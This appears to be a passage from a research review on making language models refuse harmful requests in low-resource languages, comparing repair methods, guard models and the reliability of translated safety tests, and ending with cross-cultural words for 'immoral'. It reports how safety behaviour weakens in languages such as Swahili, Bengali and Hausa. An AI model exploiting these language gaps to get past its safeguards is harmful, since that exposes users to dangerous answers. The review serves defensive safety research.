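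The method needs translated answers as well as translated requests, but not many of them. The researchers machine-translated 100 preference pairs into six languages. On MultiJail, they counted every reply except a meaningful refusal as a failure. The method reduced Llama's failure rate from 37.8% to 10.8% in Swahili and from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali, while ordinary DPO on the same data reduced it to 37.1% and 22.9%. The method lowered average scores outside English by less than a point on a knowledge test and raised them from 40.1% to 44.7% on a maths test.

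The method requires one language in which the model is already safe. When the researchers used Bengali's reward gap as the standard instead of English's, the average failure rate across languages rose from 31.9% to 58.2%.

Bu and colleagues reran MPO on their own data and got much weaker results. Qwen gave safe replies 65.5% of the time on average after MPO training, compared with 95.9% after training with the consistency loss. They warn that differences in data quality may explain why some older methods did worse than in the original papers. In Swahili, GPT-4o rated 4% of the MPO-trained Qwen's replies as safe on one test but only 0.3% as unsafe on MultiJail. The most likely explanation for these odd results is that most of the replies were garbled or irrelevant.

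### Editing weights without retraining

Sparse weight editing replaces training with a single calculation. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) find a model's safety neurons and record how strongly they respond to harmful requests in English. They then calculate a small change to the neurons' weights, intended to make the neurons respond similarly to translations of those requests.

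Let $X_{\text{low}}$ be the inputs that reach these neurons from harmful requests in a low-resource language, $X_{\text{safe}}$ the inputs from harmless requests, and $D$ the shortfall from the English response. The method chooses the weight change $\Delta W$ that minimises:

$$\lVert X_{\text{low}}\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

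The first term closes the shortfall, the second penalises any effect on harmless requests, and the third keeps the change small. The researchers also restrict $\Delta W$ to a few directions to avoid overfitting a small sample. A formula gives the best solution directly.

A case with one input and one neuron shows the trade-off. Suppose a harmful Bengali request gives the neuron an input of 2, so with a weight of 1 its response is 2, while the English response is 5. Raising the weight by 1.5 would close the gap of 3, but it would also raise the response to a harmless request with an input of 1 from 1 to 2.5. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the best compromise is to raise the weight by 1.2, which brings the response to 4.4 for the harmful request and 2.2 for the harmless one.

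A neuron in a real language model has thousands of inputs, and harmful and harmless requests can activate different inputs. An edit can then strengthen the neuron's response to harmful requests with little effect on its response to harmless ones. If both kinds of request produce the same inputs in a language, no such edit can separate them.

The edit reduced harmful answers in most languages, but often not by enough. With it, Qwen2.5-7B answered 60 of 313 harmful Bengali requests unsafely, down from 98. MPO alone reduced the number to 25, and the two together reduced it to 11. On two small Llama models, the edit reduced unsafe answers more than MPO on average, but slightly increased them in Hebrew. Scores on maths and knowledge tests mostly changed little, although the smallest Qwen model's maths score fell from 7.8% to 5.3%. The main results don't include how often the models refused harmless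 requests.

Layer swapping is meant for models that lose some of their safety behaviour while learning a language. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, fine-tune one copy of a model on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary examples in the target language and another on 2,000 English safety examples. For each layer, they calculate what share of each copy's total change from the original model occurred there. They then build a combined model, taking each layer from the copy whose share is clearly larger and averaging the two versions when the shares are similar. A finer variant makes separate choices for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer.

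The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies on MultiJail, with a Gemma model as judge.

| Model and language | Original | After language training | After layer swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 37.8 | 57.9 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | 42.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Telugu | 47.4 | 49.3 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 55.9 | 58.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Swahili | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.3 |

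Swapping helped most in Korean, which has by far the most text of these languages, and did nothing for Qwen in Swahili. The Swahili figures are also very uncertain, because the gap between the two judges' ratings is much larger than the effect of swapping. The Gemma judge rated 58.5% of the language-trained Llama's Swahili replies as unsafe, while a second judge, Qwen3Guard, rated only 17.8% as unsafe.

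The merged models scored about as well as the language-trained copies on tests of knowledge, reading and maths. But Llama's safety copy, which had no extra language training, gave fewer unsafe replies on average than the merged models. Swapping therefore makes sense mainly when the language training has improved the model enough to be worth keeping.

Soteria makes a more targeted change, adjusting only the attention heads (small units within each layer's attention component) that contribute most to harmful output in a particular language. The Soteria paper reports that this greatly reduced harmful output while preserving language quality, including in low-resource languages.

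### Calibrating the model while it runs

The few-shot gate of Aziz and colleagues leaves the weights unchanged. It relies on the signal of harm that they found in low-resource languages, which is often too weak to trigger a refusal. The gate uses the model's own activations to classify each request, then pushes the model towards refusing or answering:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of ten high-resource languages, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per language.
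2. Combine these into a space of ten dimensions. Any request's activation then reduces to ten numbers.
3. Add 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language to the high-resource ones, and train a logistic classifier on the ten numbers from each request.
4. Choose the classifier threshold that works best on these examples, and then fix it.
5. For each new request, compare the classifier's output, $g(x)$, with the threshold, $\tau$. If the output is higher, add the harmfulness direction $v$ to the activation $h$. Otherwise, remove it:

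$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + \lambda v & \text{if } g(x) > \tau \\ h - (h\cdot v)\,v & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The strength $\lambda$ is the upper quartile of harmful requests' scores minus the lower quartile of harmless requests' scores, both taken from high-resource languages. If these quartiles are 7 and 1, $\lambda$ is 6. A harmful Burmese request with a score of 4 would then move to 10, while a request classified as harmless would move to 0.

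Mistakes by the classifier therefore have large effects. If it misses a harmful request, the gate removes whatever signal might have led the model to refuse. If it wrongly flags a harmless one, the gate pushes the model hard towards refusing. The gate helps only if the classifier is more reliable than the model's ordinary behaviour.

Aziz and colleagues compared the gate with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which they adapted to use the same data. The table shows averages over three models and six low-resource languages, with selectivity in percentage points.

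| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.1 |
| Few-shot gate | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The gate was the only one of the three methods that improved selectivity. CAST increased refusals of harmful requests by eight points, but it increased refusals of harmless ones slightly more. AdaSteer made the models refuse more harmful requests than CAST did, but it also made them refuse over half of all harmless requests.

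The examples from the target language mattered most for Llama. With only high-resource examples, the gate reduced Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0, but adding the 64 target-language examples raised it to 41.5. Qwen and Gemma improved even without target-language examples. For Gemma, examples from one low-resource language worked about as well for the other five, so it might be possible to use another language's examples when a language has no labelled examples of its own. Using another language's examples worked less well for Llama.

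Side effects were small by most measures. Knowledge scores hardly changed, and replies took 0.7% to 2.2% longer to generate. But some individual results were poor, even though the average was better. In Sinhala, Qwen's refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.6% to 25.6%. In Amharic, it still refused only 32.2% of harmful requests. The harmless test requests were also easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, so the gate would probably make more mistakes on questions about medicines or household chemicals.

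### Guard models for many languages

A guard model can screen requests to a commercial assistant whose weights outsiders cannot change, and it does not depend on the assistant's ability to recognise harm. But the guard must also work in the user's language, and developers have tried several ways to make it do so.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) relied on similarities between languages. They started with XLM-R, a model of about half a billion weights already trained on text in 100 languages. They translated the same set of requests into all 100, averaged XLM-R's activations for each language, and grouped the averages into eight clusters. They chose one or two languages from each cluster, 13 in all, and translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into them. Then they trained XLM-R on these translations to label text as safe or unsafe, hoping that training in each language would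 also help the others in its cluster.

CREST outperformed guards of similar size and was competitive with some that were at least five times larger. Bansal and Mishra claim that it supports 100 languages, but their main language comparison covers only the 13 training languages and 11 others, including Hausa, Sinhala and Pashto. They describe all 13 training languages as high-resource, but one of them is Swahili. Their main tests outside English are machine translations, which favours CREST because it was trained on machine translations.

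PolyGuard covers fewer languages with much more data. Its training set has 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, drawn from real conversations and human-checked machine translations. The guard comes in versions with 0.5 and 2.5 billion parameters. This approach suits languages with enough conversations and reviewers, which most low-resource languages lack.

Three other guards in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues use local material:

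- CultureGuard's developers used language models to write culturally specific examples, filtered them with a safety classifier and had native speakers check them. With 386,000 examples in nine languages, the guard outperformed others trained on translated English data, and it also worked in some languages outside its training set.
- SEALGuard learned from locally sourced and translated requests in nine languages. Its defence success rate was 48% better than that of LlamaGuard, Meta's guard model.
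- LionGuard 2 covers Singapore, including local categories of harm and Singlish, which mixes English with other languages. It outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. Adding carelessly translated training data made it worse.

These results favour local data but provide little evidence about false alarms. When a guard blocks a harmless request, the user is no better off than if the assistant had refused it. Guards can also react to style instead of content, as one did with Korean answers in the fine-tuning experiment by Nikkumbh and colleagues. Developers should therefore test a guard on ordinary questions in each language, including harmless questions that contain alarming words.

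### Translating into English before classifying

A developer can translate each request into English and give the translation to an English guard instead of training a multilingual one. Lemofouet and colleagues report that Bell and others found this method detected toxic text more accurately than multilingual classifiers in most of the low-resource languages they tested.

Translation helps when the translation system handles the language better than the guard does and when the harm lies in what the request asks for. Even a clumsy translation of the Swahili request about the grandmother's PIN would probably mention the bank and the PIN, and an English guard's training data includes many examples of that kind of fraud.

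Translation is riskier when the harm depends on particular words. A translator may turn an ethnic slur into the ordinary name of the group, or translate a slang term for a drug literally. The English guard then receives a harmless sentence. Liang and colleagues warn that translation can change or lose the harmful intent and that it delays every request. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes similar losses when a message combines several kinds of harm. It also describes a project to preserve toxicity when translating text that mixes languages.

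LionGuard 2's poor results with translated data are consistent with the result from Bell and others. The translated data in LionGuard 2 were training examples, which can teach a guard unnatural wording. Bell and others translated incoming requests, which leaves the English guard's training unchanged. Both approaches lose slurs and slang if the translator drops them.

To test whether the translator or the guard is responsible for missed harm, native speakers can write harmful and harmless messages, each with a careful English translation. If the guard flags the careful translations of harmful messages but not the machine translations, the machine translator is losing the harmful meaning. If it flags neither, the guard needs better training on that kind of harm, and a better translator won't help.

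### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by the data they need, their effect in low-resource languages (where reported), and the largest model the researchers changed or trained. The rates for harmful requests are not directly comparable because the tests and judges differ.

| Method | Target-language data | Languages tested | Harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Largest model |
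|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual fine-tuning and DPO | Generated requests and answers in 44 languages | 60 | Harmful answers, Llama, all languages: 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 8B |
| Consistency loss | 2,835 translated requests, no answers | 15 | Unsafe replies, Qwen, Swahili: 30.8% → 0.6% | Not in main results | 9B |
| MPO | 100 translated requests, each with two answers | 7 | Failures to refuse, Llama, Swahili: 37.8% → 10.8% | Not in main results | 9B |
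| Sparse weight editing | Translated harmful and harmless requests | 8 | Unsafe replies, Qwen, Bengali: 31% → 19% | Not in main results | 7B |
| Layer swapping | 70,000–80,000 ordinary examples | 4 | Unsafe replies, Llama, Swahili: 58.5% → 48.8% | Not in main results | 8B |
| Few-shot gate | 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests | 6 | Refusals, three models: 43.9% → 67.2% | 9.8% → 12.7% | 9B |
| CREST guard | None beyond its 13 training languages | 24 | Classifies text, does not change refusals | Depends on false alarms | 0.5B |

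The few-shot gate depends on the model already representing harm in the target language, since it can only strengthen or remove a signal that its classifier detects. Researchers disagree about how often models have such a signal, and Aziz and colleagues accept that some languages may need new representations. Sparse weight editing has much the same dependence, because it needs harmful and harmless requests to produce different inputs to the safety neurons. Layer swapping and Soteria also reuse what the model has already learned. If the model represents a Tajik request about fraud no differently from any other Tajik sentence, none of the four methods is likely to help much.

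The consistency loss, MPO and multilingual fine-tuning assume less, because training can create a distinction that was previously weak or missing. They still need a model that understands the language well enough to learn from the examples. The consistency loss and MPO also need reliable safety behaviour in English or another language that can serve as the standard. A guard model doesn't depend on the assistant's abilities, but the guard or the translator must be able to recover the harmful meaning from the text.

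A team working on a particular language could therefore start by checking whether the model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests in a few dozen matched pairs. If they do, the gate takes little effort to try; otherwise, the team will need to train the model further or add an external guard.

All the experiments that changed a model's weights or activations used models with at most 9 billion weights, and some newer, larger models may need less repair. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of requests in English and 0.4% of translated ones, while refusing 3.5% of harmless requests. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers in English but gave them to 13.7% of the translated requests. The rates for translated requests are averages over dozens of languages, so even Qwen3.5-27B could still do much worse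 in a particular language.

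## Translated tests, locally written tests and harms that depend on place

Most of the refusal rates and repairs described so far come from tests that began in English. Researchers take a list of harmful English requests, translate it by machine, send the translations to a model and have another model label the replies. This is inexpensive and tests every language on the same content. But errors in translation or labelling can make a model look less safe in Hausa than in English when it isn't, or hide a real difference. A translated test also covers only the harms in the original English list.

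### Errors from translation and labelling

Upadhyaya and Sikdar translated English test questions with Google Translate. Human proofreaders checked 100 translations per language and accepted about 97% of them. Three models then judged the replies to the questions.

Other checks have found far more errors. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found errors in 71% of Bengali and 36% of Malay safety prompts that a language model had translated. Its standard was probably stricter, since prompts had to fit the local culture and keep the original harmful intent. After a second round in which models criticised and revised the translations, the error rates fell to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay.

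Machine translation also tends to soften harmful language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, noticed this when they translated 10,000 English safety examples into Hausa. Editors who corrected 3,000 of them had to restore harmful meaning. If a softened request is no longer harmful and a model answers it, a test that counts refusals would record a failure, creating a false gap between Hausa and English. A test that looks for harmful content would record a safe reply, without showing how the model handles the original request.

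The translations that Aziz and colleagues used may have the same problem. They translated their prompts back into English and measured how similar the results were to the originals. In all 22 languages, the harmful requests came back less similar than the harmless ones. In Khmer, the harmful requests scored 88.1 out of 100 and the harmless ones 91.5. The translations could have softened the harmful requests, or those requests could have been harder to translate.

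The rules for labelling replies can matter even more. In the Hausa study, Gemini labelled all 500 of Qwen2.5-7B's replies to harmful prompts as safe, which gave the model a refusal rate of 100%. But it also rated 96.2% of the replies as low quality, and the researchers found that the model often failed to engage with the prompt. Aziz and colleagues instead told their judge to count a garbled reply as a failure to refuse. In Dahir's Somali test, where most of the same Qwen model's replies were unclear, its failure rate would be 4% if unclear replies counted as safe and 75% if they counted as failures.

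### Which languages researchers have tested

The systematic review by Lemofouet and colleagues, from August 2026, shows how little of this work covers African languages. The team found about 1,500 records in three databases and cut them to 242 by removing duplicates and filtering by keyword. A Claude model and then the researchers screened these, leaving 50 studies. The review names only three African safety tests: Faruna's small test in four Nigerian languages, UbuntuGuard, and Uhura, which is mainly about truthfulness and science questions.

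The review covers only papers in English, and several other African resources appeared in 2026, including LoDNA, Oppong and colleagues' set of requests in four African languages, and *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten. But an earlier review by Krasnodębska and colleagues found the same imbalance worldwide. Of the datasets they examined, 89.7% included at least one language from the best-resourced of Joshi and colleagues' six classes. Only 7.7% included a language from the class with virtually no text, which contains most of the world's languages.

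Descriptions of these tests are not always reliable. The August review describes SEALSBench, a Southeast Asian test, as built around regional risks and native-language prompts. But according to *SEALGuard* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, the prompts were originally in English and were translated into nine languages with Google Translate. SEALSBench results are therefore weak evidence of how models respond to locally written requests.

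### UbuntuGuard and its translated rules

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions from African experts. A Google-led project had asked 155 health workers, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and others in six countries to write questions that might elicit harmful replies from a model. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the risks of smoking.

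AI models wrote the rest of the test. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then put the rules and conversations into African languages. For Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, one native speaker per language checked 20 items. The researchers used these judgements to set a minimum score for an automatic measure of translation quality.

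This filter removed over a third of the test, leaving 2,307 items in ten languages. It kept all 435 Swahili items but only 98 of 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja. It removed every item in Tumbuka, a language of Malawi, because the translations scored close to zero. The remaining items are those that Google Translate handled well, so the test may be easier than one that speakers of Igbo or Nyanja would write.

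The researchers asked 15 models to decide whether each conversation broke the rules. They scored each model out of 100 using F1, which combines the share of violations the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and rules translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
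| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

Translating the conversations lowered most scores substantially, so even strong models had more trouble recognising violations in African languages. gpt-oss-safeguard-120B lost another 29.5 points when the rules were translated too. These results, in the last column, are harder to interpret because a company using the model in Nigeria could leave its rules in English.

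A guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67 if about half the conversations break the rules, as the design implies. PolyGuard scores lower than that even in English. PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 apply fixed categories of harm and cannot take new rules into account, so their scores partly reflect a different definition of harm.

The best evidence on local content comes from the English version, where language isn't an obstacle. Models did slightly worse there on topics that depend more on local norms, with average error rates of 6.5% for politics and 6.3% for culture and religion, compared with 5.7% for health and 5.3% for education.

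### Local harms in Indonesia

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) relied much more on native speakers. Its first set has 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian. The researchers translated 1,472 from English collections, then corrected the language and replaced foreign details, such as changing a US social security number to an NIK, the Indonesian identity number. The other 1,042 concern Indonesian matters such as religious tensions, disputed history, separatism, supernatural practices and distortions of Pancasila, the state philosophy. The researchers wrote 321 of these by hand, used a language model to write variations, and checked all of them.

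They then chose 500 prompts and produced versions in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers edited the machine-made versions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies for five of the ten models, with GPT-4o as judge. The last three models were built for Southeast Asia or Indonesia.

| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
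|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |

SahabatAI, which was made for Indonesia, gave more unsafe replies than GPT-4o in every language variety, so building a model for a region evidently doesn't make it safe there. Formality made less difference than language, and Sailor2 was safer in colloquial Indonesian than in formal Indonesian.

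A purely translated test would have missed many of the failures. In formal Indonesian, Sailor2 gave unsafe replies to 57 of the 123 prompts on Indonesian matters (46%) and 144 of the 377 general ones (38%). It did somewhat worse on the local prompts overall, but worse still on general misinformation, at 61%. Fine-tuning on safe replies in formal Indonesian reduced its unsafe replies from 201 to 35 in that language and from 196 to 45 in Javanese. IndoSafety has no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the model also began refusing ordinary questions.

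Local prompts also expose a problem with counting refusals. Gemma-2-9B gave unsafe replies to under 5% of the 500 prompts in both formal and colloquial Indonesian. But when Aziz and colleagues ran it on IndoSafety in all five varieties, it refused only 14.9% of the prompts. The two evaluations used different judges, but most of the replies that weren't refusals were apparently acceptable. Azmi and colleagues want a model asked about disputed history to explain that several interpretations exist. A refusal count would treat that answer as a failure, so a repair that made the model refuse the question would look like an improvement.

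The scoring also depends on who defines harm. Under IndoSafety, for example, models should not advocate separatism, a standard that not everyone in Indonesia would accept.

### Finding prompts in existing text

Researchers can also collect harmful text that people have already written. LinguaSafe combines such text with translated prompts and culturally adapted ones. It has 45,000 entries in 12 languages, of which Ning and colleagues class only Malay and Bengali as low-resource.

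The results don't follow the usual pattern closely. On a scale where higher scores are worse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English and 24.0 in Bengali. But its lowest score was in Thai (5.9) and its highest in Hungarian (28.3), both medium-resource languages. Qwen2.5-7B scored worse in English (27.6) than in either low-resource language. Some of this variation may come from the prompts, because the native material differs between languages. The main results give scores by language and type of harm, but not by how the prompts were made, so they can't show how much difference local writing makes.

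Text written by native speakers can still be poor test material. Ning and colleagues cite a finding by Jain and others that naturally occurring toxic text leads models to produce more toxic output than translated text does. But Azmi and colleagues examined the Indonesian part of Jain's dataset and found mostly news reports about deaths and accidents. LinguaSafe avoided some of this noise by filtering its text with two guard models, though guards that can't detect a local slur could have removed examples that a local test needs.

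The August review lists two more regional tests. SEA-SafeguardBench, by Tasawong and others, focuses on social and cultural risks in Southeast Asia. Qorgau, by Goloburda and others, covers Kazakh and Russian in bilingual settings. This pairing is useful because far more text exists in Russian than in Kazakh. If a model handled the same question about Kazakhstan well in Russian but badly in Kazakh, a lack of local knowledge would be unlikely to explain the difference.

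### Toxic products in Hausa

Inuwa-Dutse's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025) gives an example of a harm that translated tests would almost certainly miss. He asked OpenAI's open model in Hausa about the health benefits of two locally sold products, *fiya-fiya*, an insecticide containing cypermethrin, and *shinkafar bera* (literally "rat's rice"), a rat poison made from aluminium phosphide.

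The model described *fiya-fiya* as the leaf of the moringa tree and said it was good for health. It identified *shinkafar bera* as a locust and began listing what 100 grams of it contains. In a survey of 61 people, 98% knew that the products were toxic, and the rest did not recognise them.

Inuwa-Dutse blames too little safety training in Hausa and a tendency to favour fluent text over truth and safety. The replies suggest a more basic cause, that the model had not learned what the names meant. Training it to refuse requests about poison would not help if it interprets the request as being about a leaf. It would need to learn the names or learn to flag those it doesn't recognise.

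An English test would be unlikely to include this question, because nobody writing harmful requests in English would ask about the health benefits of rat poison. Even if someone did, the problem arises only with a trade name that sounds harmless. A translator would probably translate "rat poison" with a Hausa phrase that mentions poison, and the model might then recognise the danger.

A standard judge might also miss the danger. Translated into English, the reply about *fiya-fiya* is an ordinary passage on the benefits of moringa leaves. Only someone who knows the product would see that the reply could lead a reader to swallow insecticide. Counting refusals is also a poor measure, because the best reply is a warning. A refusal without an explanation would leave the user unaware that the product was toxic.

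This case shows that such failures occur, but not how often. It involves one model and a few examples, and the questions assumed that the products had benefits. The survey also suggests that most local people would spot the mistake. The danger is greatest for a child or a newcomer who doesn't know the product.

### Harms that change in translation

Local meaning can also disappear when a message contains more than one kind of harm. The August review reports that Shukla and others (2026) found that these messages often change meaning in translation, and that safety systems then miss the culturally specific part. For example, if a translation dropped an ethnic slur from a message that also promoted a fake cure, the message would still be harmful, but its hate speech label would be much less accurate. If a model then flagged only the fake cure, the test would count an error the translation caused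 against the model.

### How reliable the judges are

The review also cites Vajjala (2025), who argues that inconsistent annotation and culturally biased tests, as well as the models themselves, contribute to poor safety results. In the audit by Aziz and colleagues, people checked GPT-4o-mini's labels on 600 replies, 100 in each of six low-resource languages, and agreed with 92.5% of them. Agreement ranged from 88% in Burmese to 97% in Swahili.

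Agreement of 92.5% is less impressive than it sounds because refusals were rare. A judge that labelled every reply "not a refusal" would have agreed with the people 78.8% of the time. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified 114 of the 127 refusals, but it also labelled 32 of the 473 other replies as refusals. These error rates can be used to correct a measured refusal rate:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{measured}} - f}{s - f}$$

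Here $s$ is the share of real refusals that the judge identifies (114/127, or 0.898), and $f$ is the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as refusals (32/473, or 0.068). For the low-resource language averages, the formula raises the harmful refusal rate only from 43.9% to 44.7% but lowers the harmless refusal rate from 9.8% to 3.7%, so refusal selectivity rises from 34 points to about 41. If the judge's error rates are the same for replies to harmful and harmless requests, as this correction assumes, the models distinguished the two kinds of request somewhat better than the published figures show.

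The audit's annotators saw the original replies alongside machine translations into English. If they relied on the translations, they could have missed the same things the judge missed.

Changing the judge can make a gap between languages almost disappear. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of harmful requests in English and 50.5% in Korean. When Aziz and colleagues used PolyGuard instead, the rates were 97.2% and 95.6%, which reduced the gap from 42 points to less than two. With a third judge, Qwen3Guard, the gap was about 36 points. The human audit did not include Korean, so it can't show which judge was right.

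Judges can also disagree about refusals of harmless requests, and a judge that works well in English can be badly wrong in another language. For Qwen2.5-7B in Burmese, switching the judge from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3Guard raised the measured refusal rate on harmless requests from 8.4% to 26.8%, compared with a rise of less than one percentage point in English.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test in Hausa would include questions written by Hausa speakers, based on what people around them ask. The writers would also produce careful English versions, and translators would put a set of English requests into Hausa. Running both sets in both languages would separate two causes of failure that most current tests do not distinguish. A model that fails on the Hausa writers' questions even in English probably lacks local knowledge, while one that fails on them only in Hausa is more likely to have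 a problem with the language.

Tests that use local names need an extra comparison, such as asking the question about *fiya-fiya* in English, once with the Hausa name and once with "cypermethrin insecticide". If a model gives a warning only in the second case, it has information about the chemical but does not connect it to the local name.

Each question should come with a note on what a good reply must contain, so that the judge doesn't need to know local products or history. For *fiya-fiya*, the note would require the reply to identify it as an insecticide and warn against eating it. A matching harmless question, perhaps about real moringa leaves, would show whether a model warns about everything.

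Judges should sort replies into refusals, safe answers, harmful answers and unclear replies, since combining any of these can change the result. At least two native speakers per language should label a random sample of the replies, reading the original text and without seeing the judge's labels. Researchers could then report the judge's error rates for each language and correct the results for those errors.

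The test also has to include enough questions in every language. If a model fails on 10% of 500 questions, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. With the 39 items that UbuntuGuard has in Nyanja, the margin would be about 9.4 points, nearly as large as the failure rate.

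## Words for "moral" and "immoral" in different languages

*Bu daode*, the usual Mandarin translation of "immoral", covers a different set of acts from the English word. Mongolian acquired its usual translation of "morality" only in the twentieth century. Speakers of many African languages express the idea with their word for character. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether such differences are only in the words or also in the concepts.

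### Spitting, killing and *bu daode*

Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, compared how people in Western countries use "immoral" with how people in China use *bu daode*. They first checked the translation with 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 who translated "immoral" freely, 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31, given two options, all chose *bu daode* over a word closer to "evil".

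In the first study, 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing gave examples of what a "really immoral" person does. Killing was among the ten most frequent answers in Canada and Australia, but the Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Spitting in the street showed the opposite pattern.

Such answers show only what comes to mind first. In the second study, 480 students therefore classified the same 26 acts as immoral, wrong but not best described as immoral, or not wrong. In Beijing, 70% called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of the Canadians and Australians. For killing a person, the figures were 42% and 81%.

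The other 58% in Beijing all said that killing was wrong but that *bu daode* wasn't the best word for it. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students saw killing as a matter for the law, too extreme for a word about everyday conduct. Similarly, an English speaker who condemns a massacre may object to calling it "inappropriate" because the word is too weak.

The third study tested what separates "immoral" acts from other wrong ones. The researchers asked 443 people in the United States and mainland China to sort the acts again and to rate how harmful and how uncivilised each was, on six-point scales. Americans rated the acts they called immoral 1.65 points more harmful than the acts they called merely wrong, but only 0.69 points more uncivilised. Chinese participants rated the acts they called immoral 0.36 points more harmful and 0.84 points more uncivilised.

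The same pattern appeared across the 26 acts. Among Americans, the share of people who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its average harm rating, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among Chinese participants, the correlation was 0.27 for harm and 0.83 for incivility. The correlation with harm could be low even if Chinese participants cared about harm, because *bu daode* may sound too weak for killing, and fewer people would then apply it to the most harmful acts. The two groups largely agreed on which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80 between their ratings, and differed much more over what to call those acts.

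The results from Hong Kong show that the same word can mean different things to people who share a written language. Students there were asked in Chinese about the same word as students in Beijing, but their answers fell between those from Beijing and those from the West. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed heritage. They trace the mainland pattern to Confucian ethics, in which people build good character through courteous behaviour in everyday situations. That explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it.

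### "Immoral" and "uncultured"

If *bu daode* is mostly about incivility, it should be hard to tell apart from the Chinese word for "uncultured", *bu wenming*. *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* (Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, 2018) tested this by asking 349 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to each give at least five examples of either immoral or uncultured behaviour.

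The two Chinese lists shared seven of their ten most frequent items, and the top three on both were being loud in public, littering and spitting. The American lists shared only stealing. Americans otherwise associated "uncultured" with acts such as swearing, farting and picking one's nose. The Lithuanian lists shared three items.

The researchers then looked for a better Chinese match for "immoral". They asked 52 people for examples of *bu lunli*, a word that scholars often translate as "unethical". The answers included insults, fighting, adultery and neglecting duties to parents, and only two of the top ten were also in the American top ten for "immoral". Another 58 people gave examples of *bu hefa*, which means "illegal". This list shared four items with the American one: killing, stealing, cheating and rape.

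By this measure, the closest Chinese match for the American "immoral" was the word for "illegal". Dranseika and colleagues offer two explanations. The overlap could be a coincidence, because law everywhere covers the gravest wrongs, or Western ideas of morality may still contain something of the idea of law, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958. The lists don't show which explanation is right, but they suggest that Chinese speakers use separate words for public manners, duties to particular people and crime, all of which English speakers can discuss as "morality".

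### Rules and examples in Mongolian

Mongolian has no single word for the European concept of morality, the anthropologist Caroline Humphrey writes in *Exemplars and rules* (1997). The usual translation, *yos surtakhuun*, joins two words. *Yos* covers accepted rules, reason and custom, while *surtakhuun* literally means things someone has taught and refers to personal ethics.

Humphrey argues that Mongolians give more moral weight to *surtakhuun*, and especially to exemplars, the people or sayings that someone chooses to learn from. One of her friends in Inner Mongolia, a region of China, wanted to marry a Chinese woman but feared betraying his people. He decided to go ahead after reflecting that Chinggis Khan had married princesses of other nationalities. The example let him see the marriage as a way to become a less narrow person, though he did not think he resembled the emperor.

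A rule such as "do not steal" applies to everyone and should be clear and consistent with other rules, whereas Mongolians choose their own exemplars, which may conflict, and have to work out what they mean. Humphrey asked about an old saying in which a bush saves a bird from a sparrowhawk. One person took it to mean that people must help the helpless, another thought it was about justice between the weak and the strong, and a third said it meant that humans should not let nature put them to shame.

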